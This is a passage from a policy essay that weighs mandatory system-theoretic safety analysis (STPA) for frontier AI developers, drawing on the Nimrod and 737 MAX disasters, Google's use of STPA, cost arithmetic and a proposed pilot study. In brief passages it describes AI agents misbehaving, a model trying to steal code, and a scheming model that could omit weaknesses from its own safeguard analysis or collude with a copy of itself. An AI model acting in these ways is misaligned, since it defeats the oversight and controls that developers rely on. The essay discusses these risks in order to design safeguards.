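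All of this is hindsight, so a fairer test would check incidents against lists that companies wrote beforehand. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, so the company could run this test on its own records now.

It is plausible but unproven that structured assessment would prevent harm. If developers are missing hazards, these are most likely in the arrangements around a model, such as who isolates a test and who reports a breach, because companies already put a lot of work into measuring what the model itself can do.

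### Do findings change decisions?

Google's developers fixed the road-closure design because they only had to edit a document. A frontier developer would often get its findings after it had spent a great deal on a model and was nearly ready to release it. Two aviation disasters show what can happen to a formal assessment under those conditions.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, under contract to the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

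BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave found that people at several organisations had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They used the safety case to document that belief, although it was meant to test it. He concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

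His review therefore supports both sides of the argument, because a good analysis would have saved 14 lives, but the analysis that was required was not a good one. For AI, the equivalent of the Nimrod's long service record is a series of earlier models that caused no catastrophe. A team that starts from that record may write its assessment to confirm that the new model is safe too, even though that model can do things the earlier ones could not.

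The Boeing 737 MAX went through a working assessment process, but 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, using readings from a single sensor. Its engineers considered what would happen if the software activated by mistake. They rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because they expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem quickly.

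The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by activating the software, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that could activate it. In the crashes, the sensor also set off several warnings at the same time, and the crews had to work out what was happening while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. Boeing had listed the hazard, but had based its rating on an assumption it had not tested under realistic conditions.

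Snover, another Google engineer, says STPA is the only method he knows that finds the problems behind accidents in which every component worked as designed. His example, the 737 MAX, does not quite fit, because a sensor gave false readings in both crashes. STPA might still have helped, because analysts using it include the pilots in the diagram and consider what they would know at each moment. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a study in which Leveson and colleagues found that STPA identified hazards involving software and people that the usual civil aviation process left out. But Boeing had also considered the pilots, and engineers under the same pressure could have written "pilots will respond within seconds" in an STPA without examining it further.

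One scenario in Mylius's demonstration is an AI version of this problem. A team notices that a model is trying to steal code but delays shutting it down because the company wants to finish important research. The security staff don't have the authority to insist on a shutdown. An analysis can describe this situation in advance, but somebody senior still has to give the security staff that authority before the incident, when doing so is easy.

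The premise therefore holds in some organisations but not others. It is more likely to hold if the analysis starts early, somebody outside the product team can delay a release, and each important assumption has a test. A law could require these conditions more easily than it could require good judgement.

### Is it worth the cost and the delay?

The analysis itself is cheap by AI companies' standards. Suppose it takes one person five months at $50,000 a month, including overheads, or $250,000 in total. If the worst outcome is a $1 billion loss, the analysis pays for itself by reducing the chance of that loss by one in 4,000.

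Delay costs much more. If the company earns $20 billion a year and a new model will raise that by 10%, holding the model back for two weeks costs about $77 million in revenue. To make up for that, the analysis would have to reduce the chance of the same $1 billion loss by almost eight percentage points. The balance changes if the loss involves thousands of deaths, but few companies could show that any single analysis reduces the risk that much.

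These figures are invented, but they illustrate why timing matters. Much of an STPA concerns teams, decisions and safeguards, which exist before the new model does. A company can do that part while the model is still training and spend the last few weeks checking what has changed. Mylius also cites evidence from software engineering that defects cost much more to fix later in development.

These calculations also leave out who bears the losses. The company bears the whole cost of a delay, but patients bear much of the loss from a cyberattack on hospitals. A company that weighs only its own costs will therefore do less analysis than the public would want. This is the usual economic reason for a legal requirement, and it applies even if every company acts sensibly.

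Mylius expects somebody who already works in system safety to learn enough STPA for a pilot within a few weeks. But in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus reports that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. Google responded with short introductory classes and recorded lessons with homework, and it still expects an STPA expert to join each analysis.

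Google is a good comparison because it has many strong engineers and had managers who wanted the method to spread. If Google found that difficult, a law requiring STPA from every frontier developer within a year would probably produce many weak analyses. However, Google has continued to use the method. It first did so in 2020, according to slides for a USENIX conference (2025), and *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026) offered to teach it to engineers from other organisations. Google would probably have stopped by now if it thought the analyses were useless.

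**Changing models.** An analysis can go out of date within months, and Ziosi and colleagues blame the pace of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. Mylius replies that much of an STPA is reusable. When something changes, the team can use the diagram to find the affected decisions and repeat only those parts of the analysis. This should work when a company retrains a model behind the same filter, but it will work less well when the company gives its models a new kind of job, such as supervising other models, because the diagram itself changes.

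A company that delays a release while its rivals carry on may lose customers without making the world safer. Anthropic made a similar point when it withdrew its promise about acceptable risk. A legal requirement helps because it applies to every developer in the jurisdiction. It does not bind developers elsewhere, so it should be easy enough to comply with that companies don't fall far behind them.

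### Greenblatt's objection

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. A high-assurance safety case would have to show, in a way others could check, that the chance of an existential catastrophe was very low. Greenblatt thought companies were unlikely to solve the problems of security and scheming in time if powerful AI arrived within a few years. He also doubted that they would pause until they had.

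Events since then mostly fit his forecast. Anthropic withdrew the kind of promise that might have made a company wait. METR's reviewers later judged that the company's risk report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment, although Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most developers.

If Greenblatt is right, a law that required high assurance before release would either stop development or, more likely, lead developers to write documents that overstate what they know, repeating the Nimrod failure on a larger scale. But his argument does not count against less demanding work that makes particular accidents less likely. For example, a company can confirm that a test environment has no internet access without a breakthrough in detecting scheming, and this would be worth doing even if the company could never prove its models safe.

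The best reply to worries about cost is to start small. Mylius suggests beginning with the losses that matter most and adding others later. Google rarely finishes an STPA. Klein says his colleagues usually complete about 20%, because by then they have found so much to fix. They also choose what to fix partly by how cheap each fix is. Snover accepts that this departs from the original method, which came from work on systems such as nuclear plants, where engineers have to deal with every scenario.

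The compromise makes sense for a maps service, but frontier developers say their models could contribute to catastrophes, so they are more like the nuclear plant. The worst hazard could be in the 80% that nobody examined. A company that stops early should at least publish which parts it examined, so that readers don't mistake a partial analysis for a complete one.

AI could also do some of the work. Mylius thinks STPA is easier to hand over to a language model than an open-ended workshop, because it divides the analysis into small tasks with written answers. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* says that expert workshops become a bottleneck as systems grow more complex, but that simply asking a model for a list of hazards gives inconsistent results that are hard to trace. Mylius also cites the researchers Graydon and Lehman, who say engineers should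 treat AI-written safety arguments as experimental until studies show that they work.

A scheming AI model that helps to decide which safeguards it needs could leave out weaknesses to exploit later. In Mylius's demonstration, a second copy of the untrusted model might collude with the first. A company could reduce this risk by using an older or less capable model for the routine parts and giving people the final say on what to leave out.

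Together, these points support requiring developers to carry out and record a limited analysis that starts early and covers the worst losses first. Nobody has yet measured the benefit of delaying every release until a full STPA is complete, so these points do not justify requiring that.

### What should a pilot study measure?

Mylius recommends that companies without a structured method try STPA on one threat first. One or two people would learn the method, interview the staff who know the system, and draw the control structure. They would list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, then compare them with the risks the company had already identified. If they found anything new, the company would develop safeguards and repeat the analysis. It would also record the cost, the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses they could cause.

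A company could learn from this plan whether STPA had added anything, but the plan favours STPA because the existing workshops would get no extra time and nobody would count the hazards that they found and STPA missed. A fairer pilot would have a second team spend the same number of hours on the company's usual methods, and would track the findings after the analysis ended.

| Premise | What the pilot should record |
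|---|---|
| Structured methods find more | Hazards found by each team alone and by both, with severity rated by judges who don't know which team found them |
| The company was missing hazards | Which of these were already in its dated records, and which it had considered and dismissed |
| Findings change decisions | Safeguards, tests or release dates that changed within six months, and who rejected the other recommendations |
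| The benefit exceeds the cost | Hours spent by analysts and by the people they interviewed, any delay to a release, and time wasted on false alarms |

The company should also seal both lists and open them after its next few incidents, to see which team had described what happened. Near misses would count, since serious accidents are too rare to show which list was better. Results from one company on one threat would not justify a law, but three or four companies using the same forms could produce a useful comparison. If they began in January 2027 and took as long as Google's pilot, they would have their first results by June, about seven months before the Illinois audits begin.
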